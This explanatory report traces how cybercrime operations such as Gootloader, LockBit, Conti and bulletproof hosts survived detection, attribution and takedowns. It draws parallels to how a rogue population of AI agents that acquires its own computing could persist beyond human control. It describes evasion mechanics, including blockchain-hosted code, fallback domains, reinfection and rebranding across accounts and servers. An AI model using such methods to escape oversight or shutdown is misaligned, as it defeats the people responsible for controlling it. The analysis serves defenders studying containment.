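# Cybercrime operations that are known but not stopped, and what they suggest about rogue AI populations

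## What is the difference between detecting, attributing and stopping an operation?

Organised cybercrime is crime that groups commit for profit over computer networks. It includes extortion with ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), renting servers to other criminals, and online fraud. Many of these operations have stayed in business for years after security companies described their methods and police learned who ran them. Their history therefore bears on whether harmful operations in general are under control once everyone can see them.

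The question also arises for rogue AI populations. A rogue AI population is a set of AI agents that no person or organisation controls and that obtains its own computing power. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. "Rogue" means that nobody controls the agents, not that they are malicious. If a criminal directs a thousand agents, that is a cybercrime operation, and police could arrest the criminal. The same agents would be a rogue population if nobody directed them and they kept renting or hijacking the machines they ran on. Defenders might well notice such a population early, because servers, payments and network traffic all leave records. Noticing it might not be enough to stop it, and the long history of cybercrime shows what happens after defenders notice an operation.

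### How the criminal businesses fit together

A single ransomware attack often involves several businesses. Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, describes a "cybercrime-as-a-service" market in which some people build and maintain tools, and others buy or rent them for break-ins, extortion and fraud. In one branch of this market, ransomware-as-a-service, a group of developers supplies the extortion software, and affiliates carry out attacks under the group's brand for a share of the ransom. Affiliates can move to a rival if the group collapses. Such a move, by criminals or by their customers, is called displacement.

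Many ransomware groups also run a leak site, where they list their victims and publish the stolen files of those who refuse to pay. The threat of publication works only if outsiders can read the site, so these groups make themselves visible on purpose, and detecting them takes little skill.

A botnet is a set of infected machines that take commands from a remote operator, usually by contacting a command server. Defenders who seize that server cut the operator off from the whole botnet, at least until the operator sets up another server. Some criminals avoid this weakness. In a campaign called ClearFake, which the FBI's *Gootloader Malware Using SEO Poisoning and Compromised Websites to Gain Initial Access* (2026) lists as active in September 2026, hacked websites fetch malicious code from a blockchain. Because a blockchain is a public ledger that many computers keep copies of, police have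 no single server to seize there.

An operation that uses servers has to host them somewhere, and an ordinary hosting company will usually drop a customer after enough complaints. Bulletproof hosts are firms that rent out servers and knowingly ignore abuse complaints and legal demands. One such firm, Virtualine/Omegatech, housed part of the infrastructure of the password-stealing program StealC until police shut the firm down in late October 2026 (Reyes, 2026, *Operation Endgame hits Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC*). Even a bulletproof host depends on an upstream provider, a network that carries its traffic to the rest of the internet. The people running the operation often depend on a safe haven, a country whose authorities will not arrest or extradite them.

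### Five terms, and how they come apart

Public discussion tends to run together several things that defenders may or may not have achieved. The table keeps them separate.

| Term | Meaning | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Defenders notice harmful activity and recognise it as the work of one operation. | A security company publishes an analysis and gives the operation a name. |
| Attribution | Defenders establish who or what runs the operation. | A prosecutor charges a named person. |
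| Disruption | An action damages the operation. | Police seize a server or arrest an operator, or a government imposes a sanction. |
| Suppression | Disruption is strong or frequent enough that the operation does not regrow. | Measurements over months or years show no recovery. |
| Containment | The operation's size or harm stays below a stated bound, whether or not it still exists. | Counts of infections or losses remain under that bound. |

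In practice, defenders can get stuck at any of the stages in these rows, because completing one does not always lead to the next.

Investigators can detect an operation without attributing it to anyone. The FBI lists one campaign, active since December 2025, as "Fake Cloudflare lure", a name that describes the trick but doesn't identify who is behind it. Hacked websites show visitors a false pop-up, and thieves then take their passwords and cryptocurrency.

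A suspect can remain at large even after investigators attribute an operation to him. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Zehn Millionen Dollar Belohnung* concerns a man whom investigators regard as a leading figure among hackers and accuse of doing damage in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, among other places. In August 2026, investigators around the world were still looking for him, with a reward of ten million dollars on offer.

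Defenders can also skip attribution. To seize a server, police need its location, a legal order and the help of the country where it stands, but not the operator's name. This matters for rogue AI populations, which by definition would have no human operator to name. Attributing their activity would mean working out which model the agents run on, where they run and how they pay for computing power.

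A takedown is a coordinated seizure or disabling of an operation's servers, domains or accounts. It is the most visible form of disruption, but it does not guarantee suppression. Retadup is a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. The Hacker News' *Retadup Worm Resurfaces 7 Years After Takedown to Spread CoffeeLoader Malware* (2026) reports that revived Retadup servers were distributing a different piece of malware in November 2026. Someone who checked on Retadup three years after its takedown would probably have called it suppressed. Any judgement that an operation will not regrow is provisional, and a few quiet months are weak evidence for it.

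Stopping an operation does not end all the harm it causes, either. After a seizure, criminals may still hold the passwords they stole, as police warned in the case Reyes covers, and malware left on a victim's computer may keep leaking new ones. Victims may also be no better off if there is displacement, with the customers of a closed service moving to another.

Unlike the other four terms, containment describes the state of the operation rather than what defenders did. An operation that stays small because its market is small, or because its operators are content with their income, meets the definition even if nobody has acted against it.

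### The case of Gootloader

Gootloader shows how much time can pass between the stages. It is a loader, which is malware that gets onto a machine and downloads other malware (Zorz, 2026, *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins*). Criminals used it from 2018, according to the US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026), and an international police operation disrupted it in November 2026.

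Gootloader's operators broke into websites that ran on WordPress, a widely used publishing program, and planted pages built around search phrases for which few other sites competed. The phrases in the FBI's notice include "York Region Police Requirements" and "Why Should Legal Drinking Age Be 21". Someone who searched for the wording of a contract clause under a particular state's law, for example, would find the planted page next to genuine results. The page offered a document, and the download contained the malware. A filter showed visitors different content depending on their country, internet address and the page they had come from. By 2025 the main targets were American lawyers and the people who choose software for law firms.

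Gootloader's operators added infected computers to a botnet, which they used to infect more computers. They then sold access to the newly infected computers to ransomware groups, who carried out the extortion.

**Detection.** The British security company Sophos published the earliest public description of Gootloader under that name on 1 March 2021. *Gootloader Delivers A Range of Malware Including Ransomware* (2021) announced that Sophos researchers had named the platform, which was actively delivering malware in the United States, Germany and South Korea. If the Justice Department's starting date is right, Gootloader had by then been running for at least two years. Outsiders had seen parts of it before, because it grew out of the delivery system for Gootkit, a program for stealing bank details that was already six years old. In January 2025 Sophos published an analysis that used open sources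 to reveal the code on the operators' own servers, which victims never see. The takedown came 22 months later.

**Attribution** became more specific over time. Sophos' *“Gootloader” expands its payload delivery options*, the research post that accompanied the 2021 announcement, attributed the delivery method to the criminals behind Gootkit and the REvil ransomware, but did not name any of them. By November 2026, the FBI was referring to a single "Gootloader administrator" who controlled the domains, and the Dutch police mentioned a main suspect in Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026). This wording suggests that investigators have a particular person in mind, although the Dutch police did not publish a name.

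**Disruption.** On 12 November 2026 authorities announced the results of a week of action against Gootloader, StealC and a remote-control program called CastleRAT. The week was part of Operation Endgame, a multinational campaign begun in 2024 against the suppliers of ransomware groups. Against Gootloader, the Dutch police took down 14 servers and, with foreign partners, seized 218 domains and cleaned 681 infected websites. The US Justice Department reported that, with a court's permission, it had removed the malware from more than 100 servers. The American figure includes hacked WordPress sites, so it is not a second count of the 14 Dutch servers. The owners of those sites were themselves victims, and the task there was to clean the machines and leave them running.

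Nobody announced an arrest, as Reyes pointed out the day after the announcement. The Dutch police mentioned only "investigative actions" aimed at the main suspect. *Internationaler Einsatz* (Knauth, 2026) reports that German authorities count 47 arrest warrants since 2024 for Operation Endgame as a whole, but a warrant does not show that an arrest has taken place.

**Suppression.** It is too early to tell whether the operation has been stopped. An FBI official stated that the disruption would "prevent future exploitation", but only weeks have passed, and the person who ran the system may well be free. As of October 2026 the FBI had identified more than 1,000 infected WordPress sites, while police cleaned 681. The two lists may not match, and the American clean-up may account for some of the difference, but several hundred sites could still carry the infection. The domains look better covered,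 since the FBI attributed 216 to the administrator and police seized 218. The operation could also recover, as StealC did when its operators rebuilt their servers after a takedown in June 2026 and police had to return in November.

The size of Gootloader and the damage it caused remain uncertain, even though researchers have studied it under that name for more than five years and police have the operators' servers. The Justice Department counts at least 25,000 infected computers worldwide since 2018, and at least 44 ransomware victims in the United States with losses of about $28.8 million. The FBI gives a similar sum, more than $28 million, but calls it ransom payments. If the FBI's description is accurate, the total excludes what victims lost through stopped work and repairs, and the true cost was higher. The total also excludes victims outside the United States. According to Reyes, German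 police put the number of infected computers in the millions since 2020, at least eighty times the American minimum. Both figures can be true because the American one is a minimum, but nobody has publicly reconciled them.

The Dutch police say the operation took so long to stop because the criminals used a complex method and kept developing it, and the FBI's chronology supports this. In 2020 and 2021 the lure was a fake forum page. Between 2022 and 2024 the operators hid their code inside altered copies of common software libraries, and from 2025 they abused the comment function of WordPress and filtered visitors by location. Defenders could use published analyses to recognise the version that researchers had examined, but the operators could then change it. The takedown required investigators from six countries, with support from the European Union's agencies for police and judicial cooperation.

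### Three meanings of "contained"

People who call a harmful population of infected computers or AI agents "contained" may mean that it has stopped growing, that its harm is limited, or that defenders could remove it whenever they chose. The following sections examine whether known cybercrime operations were contained in each of these senses.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Growth has stopped if the number of active members no longer rises above its present level. Harm is bounded if the harm those members do in a year stays below a limit stated in advance. Without a stated limit the claim is empty, because any finite amount of harm is below some number. A population is removable at will if defenders could bring the number of active members to zero, and keep it there, within a stated time and without giving up more than they would accept.

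A population of constant size can do more harm each year if its members turn to richer targets, which AI agents could do by switching to a more capable model. A growing population might do very little harm for a long time. People who can remove a population may still leave it in place because they lack a motive or a legal basis to act. A population that nobody can remove is more worrying, even if it is stable and nearly harmless. Its harm stays low only as long as its behaviour and circumstances stay the same, and defenders have no way to keep it low if they change.

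Being able to remove an operation at will is also harder than carrying out a successful raid, because the few parts that survive a raid may be enough to restart the operation. Another WordPress campaign in the FBI's notice, DollyWay, has hit more than 20,000 sites since 2016, and over 10,000 were active in February 2025. Its operators create hidden administrator accounts, and their code reinfects a site every time someone loads a page. If a site owner deletes the malicious code but misses one of these mechanisms, the infection soon returns.

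Before November 2026, Gootloader would have passed at most one of the three tests. The public figures give totals but no yearly counts, so they don't show whether it was still growing. Its known cost in the United States averaged between three and four million dollars a year, which is small for a country of that size, so the harm could generously have been called bounded. But nobody had set or was enforcing a limit, and the targets included the US Department of War and its suppliers, where one serious intrusion could have cost far more than the average. Gootloader also failed the test of removal at will, because police did not seize its servers until November 2026, although Sophos had publicly described the operation in March 2021.

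## How long do ransomware groups survive after they are identified?

Gootloader hid from its victims, but a ransomware group lists the victims it claims on a leak site, so outsiders can count them from the first post. How long a group lasts depends a lot on whether one tracks the brand (the name and leak site) or the crew (the people who do the work). Half of the newest brands stop posting within about five months. LockBit, the largest brand of 2023, was still posting victims in the summer of 2026, more than two years after police took over its servers and prosecutors named the man they believe runs it.

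### LockBit's rise

LockBit grew out of a 2019 prototype called "ABCD", according to *Inside LockBit* (2025), a study of the group's leaked records. The U.S. Department of Justice dates LockBit's first attacks to September 2019. From early 2020, the group ran as ransomware-as-a-service. Affiliates broke into a company's network, used LockBit's online control panel to make a "build" (a copy of the ransomware prepared for that target), and negotiated with the victim through the same panel. LockBit kept 20% of each ransom and the affiliate kept the rest, according to *Unveiling the Fallout*, the security company Trend Micro's account of the group's troubles in 2024.

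The terms attracted many attackers. Trend Micro estimates that LockBit accounted for 25% to 33% of all ransomware attacks in 2023, and the UK government estimates 25%. By May 2024, US prosecutors had counted more than 2,500 victims in at least 120 countries, including 1,800 in the United States (American Hospital Association, 2024).

Fewer people made money from LockBit than its market share suggests. Of the 194 affiliates police identified, 148 had made builds of the ransomware and 119 had begun negotiating with a victim. The Hacker News (2024) reports that 39 of those 119 seem never to have received a ransom, which leaves about 80 who did. The news site GBHackers reports that police data covered more than 7,000 builds between June 2022 and February 2024. That is far more than the number of known victims over LockBit's whole life, so counting builds greatly overstates the number of successful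 attacks.

Some of LockBit's growth may have come at the expense of a rival. Twenty affiliates registered with LockBit in December 2023, about twice the monthly average of the previous year and a half. That same month, police knocked out the servers of a competing service, ALPHV, and LockBit's administrator openly invited ALPHV's affiliates to switch. Trend Micro suspects that the rise in registrations is connected to ALPHV's disruption. If so, LockBit gained affiliates from a police action against a rival two months before it began to lose its own in the same way.

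### The seizure of February 2024

On the evening of 19 February 2024, several of LockBit's dark-web sites began showing a notice that Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) controlled them. This was the public start of Operation Cronos, an international police operation led by the NCA. Officers had already been inside LockBit's systems collecting data. The NCA says it took the main administration environment, the leak site, the source code and information about the affiliates. It also obtained decryption tools for around 2,500 victims, according to the HIPAA Journal.

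The next day police reopened the leak site in its old design. The countdown timers that LockBit had used to threaten victims with publication now counted down to the release of press statements and indictments. Affiliates who logged in to the control panel saw a personal message saying that police had taken over and might contact them. Prosecutors charged two alleged members, Ivan Kondratyev and Artur Sungatov. Police also revealed that LockBit had kept stolen data that victims had paid to have deleted.

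Much of this was aimed at LockBit's reputation. Affiliates can choose among many ransomware services, and they have to trust the one they pick with their identity and income. In the market for botnets and loaders, by contrast, Trend Micro says customers return to a rebuilt product if it works. It says a ransomware service that has lost its affiliates' trust has more trouble recovering, which may be why such groups usually come back under a new name. LockBit's administrator, known as LockBitSupp, was also badly placed to reassure anyone, because two of the main criminal forums, Exploit and XSS, had recently banned the account.

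The same tactic might do little against a rogue AI population. Copies of a single model that recruit no affiliates have no brand to discredit. They could still depend on people who rent them servers or move money for them, though.

### The return, and the naming of Khoroshev

LockBit had new sites running within days. LockBitSupp announced them on 24 February and listed fbi.gov as the first victim. When the countdown for that entry ended, the site displayed a long statement but no FBI data.

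Trend Micro followed LockBit for roughly the next month. In the first three weeks it found one small cluster of new attacks, an email campaign against targets in South Korea. In one negotiation there, the demand was $2,800, far below what the group normally asked.

LockBit's new leak site listed 95 victims, which gave a very different impression. Trend Micro checked the dates of the leaked files, compared the names with older posts, and found that more than two thirds were re-uploads from before the seizure. Others had appeared shortly before on the sites of rival groups, mostly ALPHV's. Seven entries disappeared before anyone could date the attacks, and 14 had no data to check. At most about ten could be confirmed as new LockBit attacks.

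During Operation Cronos, police promised to reveal who LockBitSupp was, and LockBitSupp responded by doubling a reward for that information to $20 million. Police did not name him in their February announcement. On 7 May 2024, US prosecutors published a 26-count indictment naming Dmitry Khoroshev, a 31-year-old from Voronezh in Russia, as LockBit's creator and administrator. The American government also imposed sanctions on him and offered up to $10 million for information, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian National with Developing and Operating LockBit Ransomware*. Britain froze his assets and banned him from travelling there. Khoroshev lived in Russia, where the police who wanted him could not arrest him.

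The seizure came eleven weeks before the public naming, and the seizure did more measurable damage. The National Crime Agency reported that by May the average number of monthly LockBit attacks in the UK had fallen by 73% and the remaining attackers seemed less skilled. GBHackers reports that the number of active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69 by then. The agency led the operation and had an interest in its success, but Trend Micro's infection data also show a clear drop.

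In August 2024, authorities also arrested a suspected LockBit developer in France and two people in the UK with suspected links to LockBit affiliates. Spanish police arrested a man suspected of running some of LockBit's servers.

In spring 2025 an unknown intruder broke into LockBit's systems and defaced its control panels with the message "Don't do crime, CRIME IS BAD xoxo from Prague" and a link to a copy of an internal database. According to Arete's *LockBit Ransomware Group Suffers Data Breach*, the database listed 75 users of the affiliate panel, including administrators, with their passwords in plain text. It also held nearly 60,000 bitcoin addresses and 4,442 negotiation messages dated from 19 December 2024 to 29 April 2025.

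LockBit did not intend to make these messages public, so they are much harder to explain as publicity than a leak site, which a group can pad with old or invented names. The messages suggest that LockBit was still extorting real victims more than a year after losing its servers. *Inside LockBit*, which examines 51 of the negotiations, describes a stable set of methods that affiliates used on one victim after another.

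### How much of LockBit came back?

Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025) reports that LockBit stopped publishing new victims after the leak, in the second quarter of 2025. LockBitSupp, the group's administrator, remained free and was still posting on the RAMP forum, writing in May, "We always rise up after being hacked". In September 2025, on its sixth anniversary, LockBit released version 5.0 and invited new affiliates to join for a deposit of about $500 in bitcoin. It also asked the XSS forum to lift its ban on the group, but the forum's members voted against this.

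In October the security company Check Point announced that LockBit was back, citing attacks on a dozen organisations in September. Half of those attacks used the new version. The other half are weaker evidence because they used version 3.0. The tools for building that version leaked in 2022, and criminals with no connection to LockBit have been able to use it since, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New LockBit Ransomware Victims Identified by Security Researchers*.

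LockBit's victim count later rose. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) counted 163 LockBit victims in the first quarter of 2026, the fourth most of any group, and called the comeback "confirmed". But *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the count fell in each following quarter. By the third quarter LockBit was no longer among the ten largest groups.

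| Period | LockBit's victims | Reasons for caution |
|---|---|---|
| About a month from late February 2024 | 95 posted | More than two thirds were re-uploads |
| April to June 2025 | Posting stopped | The panel still held negotiations up to 29 April |
| September 2025 | 12 identified | Half involved the leaked version 3.0 |
| October to December 2025 | 79 posted | Most may have appeared on a single day |
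| January to March 2026 | 163 posted | Some may be recycled or fictional |
| April to June 2026 | Fewer than 163 posted | |
| July to September 2026 | Fewer again | Outside the top ten |

Black Kite's *Threat Actors Surge*, a security company's review of the year to March 2026, records 53 LockBit victims posted on 26 December 2025 alone. If its count is comparable with Check Point's, that day accounts for two thirds of the quarter's total. In 2024, Trend Micro treated such batches as a sign that one person was filling the site, because affiliates normally post victims one at a time as their negotiations fail. Alternatively, affiliates may have broken into many networks before the relaunch and waited until then to post the victims. Check Point Research suggests this for January 2026, when LockBit posted 85 victims, followed by 33 in February and 45 in March. Its analysts saw the partial recovery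 in March as typical of a service rebuilding its affiliate base, provided the posts were genuine.

Even if every post was genuine, LockBit did not regain its old position. By Check Point's count, it accounted for 20 to 30% of all leak-site posts before the seizure. In the first quarter of 2026 it posted 163 victims, a little under 8% of the total. This drop in share understates LockBit's recovery, because the total number of posts had roughly doubled since the first quarter of 2024. If quarterly totals in 2023 were similar to the total for the first quarter of 2024, LockBit was then posting about 200 to 300 victims a quarter, and 163 would be more than half of its former volume.

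That level did not last. The tracking service RansomLook counted 18 LockBit posts in the 30 days to 22 August 2026 on its *Lockbit5* page, about 2% of the monthly total for all groups. One explanation from researchers, reported by Pogorelec, is that the affiliates who left in 2024 may have formed new partnerships and seen no reason to return. According to Cisco Talos, former LockBit affiliates probably contributed to the success of Akira and Play, two of the most active groups of 2025.

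LockBit's victims have also shifted geographically. More than half used to be American, but only 21% were in early 2026, when larger shares came from Italy, Brazil and Turkey. Check Point Research thinks the administrator may be steering attacks away from countries that pursue ransomware groups hard, but leaves open whether the new affiliates simply come from elsewhere. LockBit is now a much smaller danger to American companies, but it was behind 37% of the ransomware victims posted in Mexico that quarter.

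LockBit has therefore survived as a brand, still run under the same administrator's alias, but it has lost most of its attack volume. In the first section's terms, its growth had stopped by mid-2026. Nobody has shown that it is removable at will, since it was able to restart after one of the most elaborate police operations against any ransomware group.

### Evil Corp and the use of another group's name

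The data from Operation Cronos also exposed a member of another cybercrime group, Evil Corp. On 1 October 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned seven people for their association with the group, which had already been sanctioned. On the same day the NCA revealed that one of the seven, Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, had worked as a LockBit affiliate. He was responsible for more than 60 LockBit builds and had tried to extort over $100 million, according to Arete's *Recent Sanctions Reveal LockBit and Evil Corp Links*.

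Sanctions give a crew a good reason to work under someone else's name. An American company that pays a sanctioned group may break the law, so a victim who recognises the attacker is less likely to pay. If the crew uses LockBit's software and leak site, the victim sees only LockBit. We don't know whether this was Ryzhenkov's motive, and one man's case does not establish that Evil Corp as a whole moved to LockBit. But a count of attacks under the name Evil Corp would have missed all of his attacks.

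Attribution is also harder because LockBit's 194 affiliates used the same software, so identifying an attack as LockBit's does not identify who carried it out. Investigators connected Ryzhenkov to his builds only after they had obtained LockBit's internal records.

### Conti and the people who outlasted it

Conti used that name for only about two years, but some of the people behind it had worked in cybercrime for much longer. *Money Over Morals* (2023), a business analysis of the group, treats Conti as the successor to Ryuk, a ransomware service that scaled down in March 2020. Leftover money from Ryuk probably funded Conti's start. Both groups got into victims' machines using TrickBot, malware made by a group that shared members and duties with Conti. Many of TrickBot's members had worked on Dyre, an earlier trojan (malware disguised as something harmless), and moved to TrickBot after Dyre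 was taken down in 2015. One member, known as "max", appears both in an arrest warrant over TrickBot and in Conti's leaked internal records.

Conti dissolved in 2022. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine exposes ransomware network extorting US oil, healthcare firms* that many of its members moved to other ransomware groups, including Black Basta and Royal. Some may have gone to LockBit. Trend Micro found that an affiliate called "Finn" registered with LockBit one month after Conti closed, and a leading TrickBot programmer had used the same alias. Another LockBit affiliate, "Stanton", shared a name with someone who had disguised malware for Conti. Both matches could be coincidences, since most of the affiliates' usernames were common first names, and Trend Micro acknowledges this possibility for Finn.

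In a better-documented case, a man called Nefedov worked with Conti and then Black Basta under the alias "Tramp" before running a group called Devman, according to Check Point Research. Devman posted 82 victims in the last quarter of 2025. Interpol added him to its wanted list in January 2026, and all three of Devman's sites were offline by early February. The timing suggests that the listing played a part, but he has moved between brands before and could set up another.

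Police have caught some former members. In September 2026 an American court sentenced Oleksii Lytvynenko, a Ukrainian, to four years in prison for his part in the Conti conspiracy, which had infected the computers of more than 1,000 victims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Wire Fraud Conspiracy* (2026).

Two months later, on 18 November 2026, Ukrainian prosecutors and the FBI announced action against a group of at least 27 people. They linked it to a wider network of more than 60 people, including former Conti members, in eight jurisdictions. Police had searched 66 places in Kyiv and 11 regions and arrested four people they regard as key members. A court ordered all four held, with the option of bail, according to h.ua's *Україна та США викрили хакерську мережу, яка отримала понад $40,5 млн викупу* (2026).

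At least 28 companies had paid this group a combined $40.5 million. Its members called employees, posing as technical support staff, and had built a system that automated some of these calls with AI-generated voices. The attacks in the court records run from August 2024 to June 2026. In the latest, a health care company paid $5 million. By then, the Conti name had been out of use for about four years.

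The authorities have not said which of the four suspects, if any, belonged to Conti, or which ransomware the group used. Marchive (2026), in *Ransomware : que sait-on des quatre affidés de Chaos interpellés ?*, reports that the four carried out some of their attacks under the brand Chaos. So the case shows that people from Conti remained part of an active extortion network, but not that Conti's organisation had survived intact under a new name.

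### The dates side by side

The detection column in the table gives the start of activity for LockBit and Conti. Ransomware victims receive a ransom note, so these groups were detected soon after their first attacks. The dates for Evil Corp are only upper limits.

| Group | Detection | Attribution | First disruption | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | September 2019 | Two alleged members charged in February 2024, alleged administrator in May 2024 | Seizure of servers, 19 February 2024 | Active, but outside the ten largest groups |
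| Evil Corp | Before October 2024 | Before October 2024; a member linked to LockBit that month | Sanctions, before October 2024 | Unclear; at least one member had worked under LockBit's name |
| Conti | 2020 | Individual members over several years | Takedown of its forerunner Dyre, 2015; the Conti brand ended in 2022 | Brand gone, some former members active until at least mid-2026 |

LockBit operated for almost four and a half years before the first disruption on this list. The row for Conti has no comparable figure because the answer depends on where the count starts. Some of the people behind Conti may have stayed in business for more than a decade after police first acted against them in the takedown of Dyre, but the group used the name Conti for two years.

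### Famous survivors are not a fair sample

These three groups became famous because they lasted long enough to attack many victims, so a history of ransomware based on them will exaggerate how long a typical group lasts.

Müller and Yannikos (2026) merged the records of two public trackers and removed duplicates for *Analyzing Concentration, Temporal Routines and Targeting in Public Ransomware Leak Site Data*. The resulting dataset contains 27,629 leak-site posts from 325 groups up to March 2026. The number of posts per group ranged from one to 3,038. Fifteen groups accounted for more than half of all posts, while the 190 smallest groups, 58% of all groups, together accounted for less than 5%.

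Few people outside the security industry have heard of most ransomware brands, and many brands are short-lived. Black Kite compared brands first seen between April and September 2025 with those first seen in the same months of 2024, following both sets for equal periods. The median lifespan fell from 12.8 months to 4.9. TechRadar's *The average ransomware group only lives for two years* reports an older IBM figure of 17 months, but this is a mean, which a few long-lived groups can raise, so it isn't directly comparable with the two medians.

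The 4.9-month median may still be too short, because lifespans of this kind usually run from a brand's first post to its last, and a brand that stops posting has not always shut down. LockBit, for example, would have looked finished in the summer of 2025. But the median would change little however long the surviving half of the 2025 brands last.

Police action explains only some of these endings. Spanish and German police dismantled a group called KillSec in 2026 and arrested three people, including a suspected operator aged 16. A brand called Orova appeared in July 2026 and listed 35 victims in August but two in September, and Pogorelec mentions no police action against it. Black Kite attributes such endings to a market that has become easier to enter and harder to stay in. It counted 61 new groups in the year to March 2026. Many of them probably failed because they could not attract affiliates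 or make victims pay, so their short lives are weak evidence that detection leads to suppression.

The famous survivors are a poor guide to the typical brand, but a fairly good guide to where the harm comes from. Most brands are small and soon disappear, while the fifteen largest groups are responsible for more than half of victims. Leak-site data are biased, however, because groups mainly publish victims who refuse to pay, so a group whose victims pay quickly will look smaller than it is.

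### Why a short-lived brand may have a long-lived crew

When a ransomware brand closes, its members keep their skills and contacts, and often their access to victims' networks. RansomHub was the largest group in Black Kite's previous annual review, with 736 victims. It disappeared in May 2025 and posted no victims in the following year. Other groups grew at the same time, Qilin most of all. Black Kite concludes that in this market "brands disappear more easily than affiliates", but warns that the data do not show that Qilin directly replaced RansomHub.

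A new ransomware brand can have experienced operators, as The Gentlemen, one of the two largest groups in the third quarter of 2026, shows. The brand launched in September 2025 and published 38 victims within weeks. Its founder, known as Hastalamuerte, had worked with Embargo, LockBit and Medusa before joining Qilin, which he left in a dispute over an unpaid commission of about $48,000. Check Point Research reports that the group held some 14,700 hacked firewall devices, and that it had probably collected them before the launch. A beginner would have needed a long time to break into that many.

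A researcher who tracked a rogue AI population by its account names or servers could make the same mistake. The accounts might close and the servers become inactive while copies of the same model kept running elsewhere with the same stolen passwords. The researcher would then record one population as removed and another as new.

Conversely, a brand may look long-lived partly because different people have used it. Outsiders can use LockBit's leaked tools, and researchers have asked whether rival criminals used the name of another group, ShinyHunters, for an attack in September 2026.

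Payments can help link a ransomware crew's old and new brands, since a crew that changes its name may keep sending its money to the same places. *Showing the Receipts* (2024) traces ransom payments on the blockchain and labels each address by the ransomware family to which it sent the most money. The results included several rebrandings that were already publicly known, which is a reason to trust the method. Most of the families also overlapped heavily with one another, so the number of ransomware brands and the speed at which they disappear are poor measures of how many separate crews there are or how long they last. The overlap is not a count of rebrandings, however, because some of it may come from affiliates who work for several services at once.

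## How do criminal hosting companies stay online when their owners are known?

Ransomware crews can easily change their names, but they still need servers, and many rent them from bulletproof hosts. These hosts are often easier to identify than their customers. Some are registered companies with a named director, and a public database lists the network addresses they use. Media Land, a St Petersburg company whose customers included LockBit, was one such host. A journalist published its director's passport in 2019, more than six years before the first sanctions against him.

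### How a hosting company connects to the internet

A machine needs a numerical address for others to reach it over the internet. Organisations called regional internet registries hand out these addresses in blocks. The registry for Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia is RIPE NCC, in Amsterdam, and its database shows who holds each block. A hosting company can hold its own blocks or lease them from someone else.

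A company that runs its own network also gets a network number from the registry (formally an autonomous system number, or ASN). Its routers use that number when they announce to neighbouring networks which addresses they can deliver traffic to. The neighbours pass the announcement on, and within minutes networks around the world have a path to those addresses.

Some neighbouring networks are peers, which exchange traffic only between their own customers and the host's. The host reaches everyone else through its upstream providers. If all of those providers stop passing on its route announcements, its servers keep running but hardly anyone can reach them. If only one stops, the traffic usually shifts to the others.

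Most abuse complaints never reach the upstream provider, because an ordinary host takes the reported machine offline and closes the account, as the security company Intel 471 explains. A bulletproof host may instead warn the customer in time to move, or delay the process until the complainant gives up, according to Recorded Future (2021).

Virtualine, a host whose domain name the FBI seized in October 2026, once boasted on a forum that it had "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists". *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) reports that authorities in Germany, Canada and Australia complained to Virtualine in January 2026 about a forum that sold sexual images of minors, but Virtualine did not cut it off.

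A complainant who gets nowhere with the host can try someone else, but each option has a weakness.

| What to cut | Who can do it | How the host can respond |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's server | The host, the data centre, or police in that country | Restore the service on another machine |
| The host's own domain name | The company that manages the name, often on a court's order | Register a new name |
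| The address block | The regional registry | Move the block to another company first |
| The upstream connection | The upstream provider | Buy a connection elsewhere |
| Traffic to and from the host | Any network, but only for its own users | Change addresses |
| Payments and contracts | Governments, through sanctions | Trade through a front company |

Upstream providers have the most direct power of the parties in this table. They can make a whole hosting company unreachable by ending a contract, without entering a data centre or waiting for a court. But they lose a paying customer by doing so, and that customer may find another provider the same week.

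### McColo, the host that was cut off

McColo was a hosting company in San Jose, California, that housed the command servers of several of the world's largest spam botnets. Researchers had collected evidence of this, and the journalist Brian Krebs, then at the *Washington Post*, took it to the companies that connected McColo to the internet. On 11 November 2008 the two main ones, Hurricane Electric and Global Crossing, disconnected McColo without an order from the police or a court.

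The infected computers that sent the spam were still running in homes and offices, but many could no longer get instructions. Spam around the world fell almost at once, by half to three quarters according to most estimates. About four months later, in the second half of March 2009, Google, which filtered email for businesses, found that spam had returned to its level before the disconnection.

The botnets recovered because the disconnection had removed only their command servers. A few days after the cut-off, McColo got back online for some hours through another carrier. The operators of the Rustock botnet used that time to direct their infected computers to servers elsewhere. The malware of another botnet, Srizbi, calculated new domain names to try whenever it lost contact with its servers. The security company FireEye registered those names before the criminals could, but stopped after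 about two weeks because of the cost, and the operators regained control.

The disconnection put McColo out of business for good, but it reduced spam for only one winter. It was also unusually easy to carry out, because McColo kept its servers in one American city and depended on two large carriers that did business in the United States and cared about their reputations there.

### Media Land

Aleksandr Volosovik, known on criminal forums as Yalishanda, was renting servers to criminals by around 2010. In a 2011 advertisement, he allowed customers to host spyware and tools for breaking into computers, but not to send spam from his machines. He may have banned spam because sending it quickly gets a host's addresses onto blocklists.

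Intel 471 knew his real name by 2017 but chose not to reveal it. KrebsOnSecurity (2019), the news site that Krebs now runs, publicly identified him as Volosovik in July 2019. Volosovik had once applied to a Russian payment company for help with a business selling counterfeit watches and attached a scan of his passport, and the company's emails later leaked. A Russian business register also listed him as the director of Media Land. Krebs predicted that Volosovik would probably not be arrested as long as he stayed in Russia or a neighbouring ally, particularly since he ran a registered company and filed the required reports.

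On 19 November 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia jointly sanctioned Volosovik, two associates, Media Land and its sister companies, according to The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support*. Sanctions forbid people and companies in the countries that impose them to do business with the target, but they do not take a server in St Petersburg offline.

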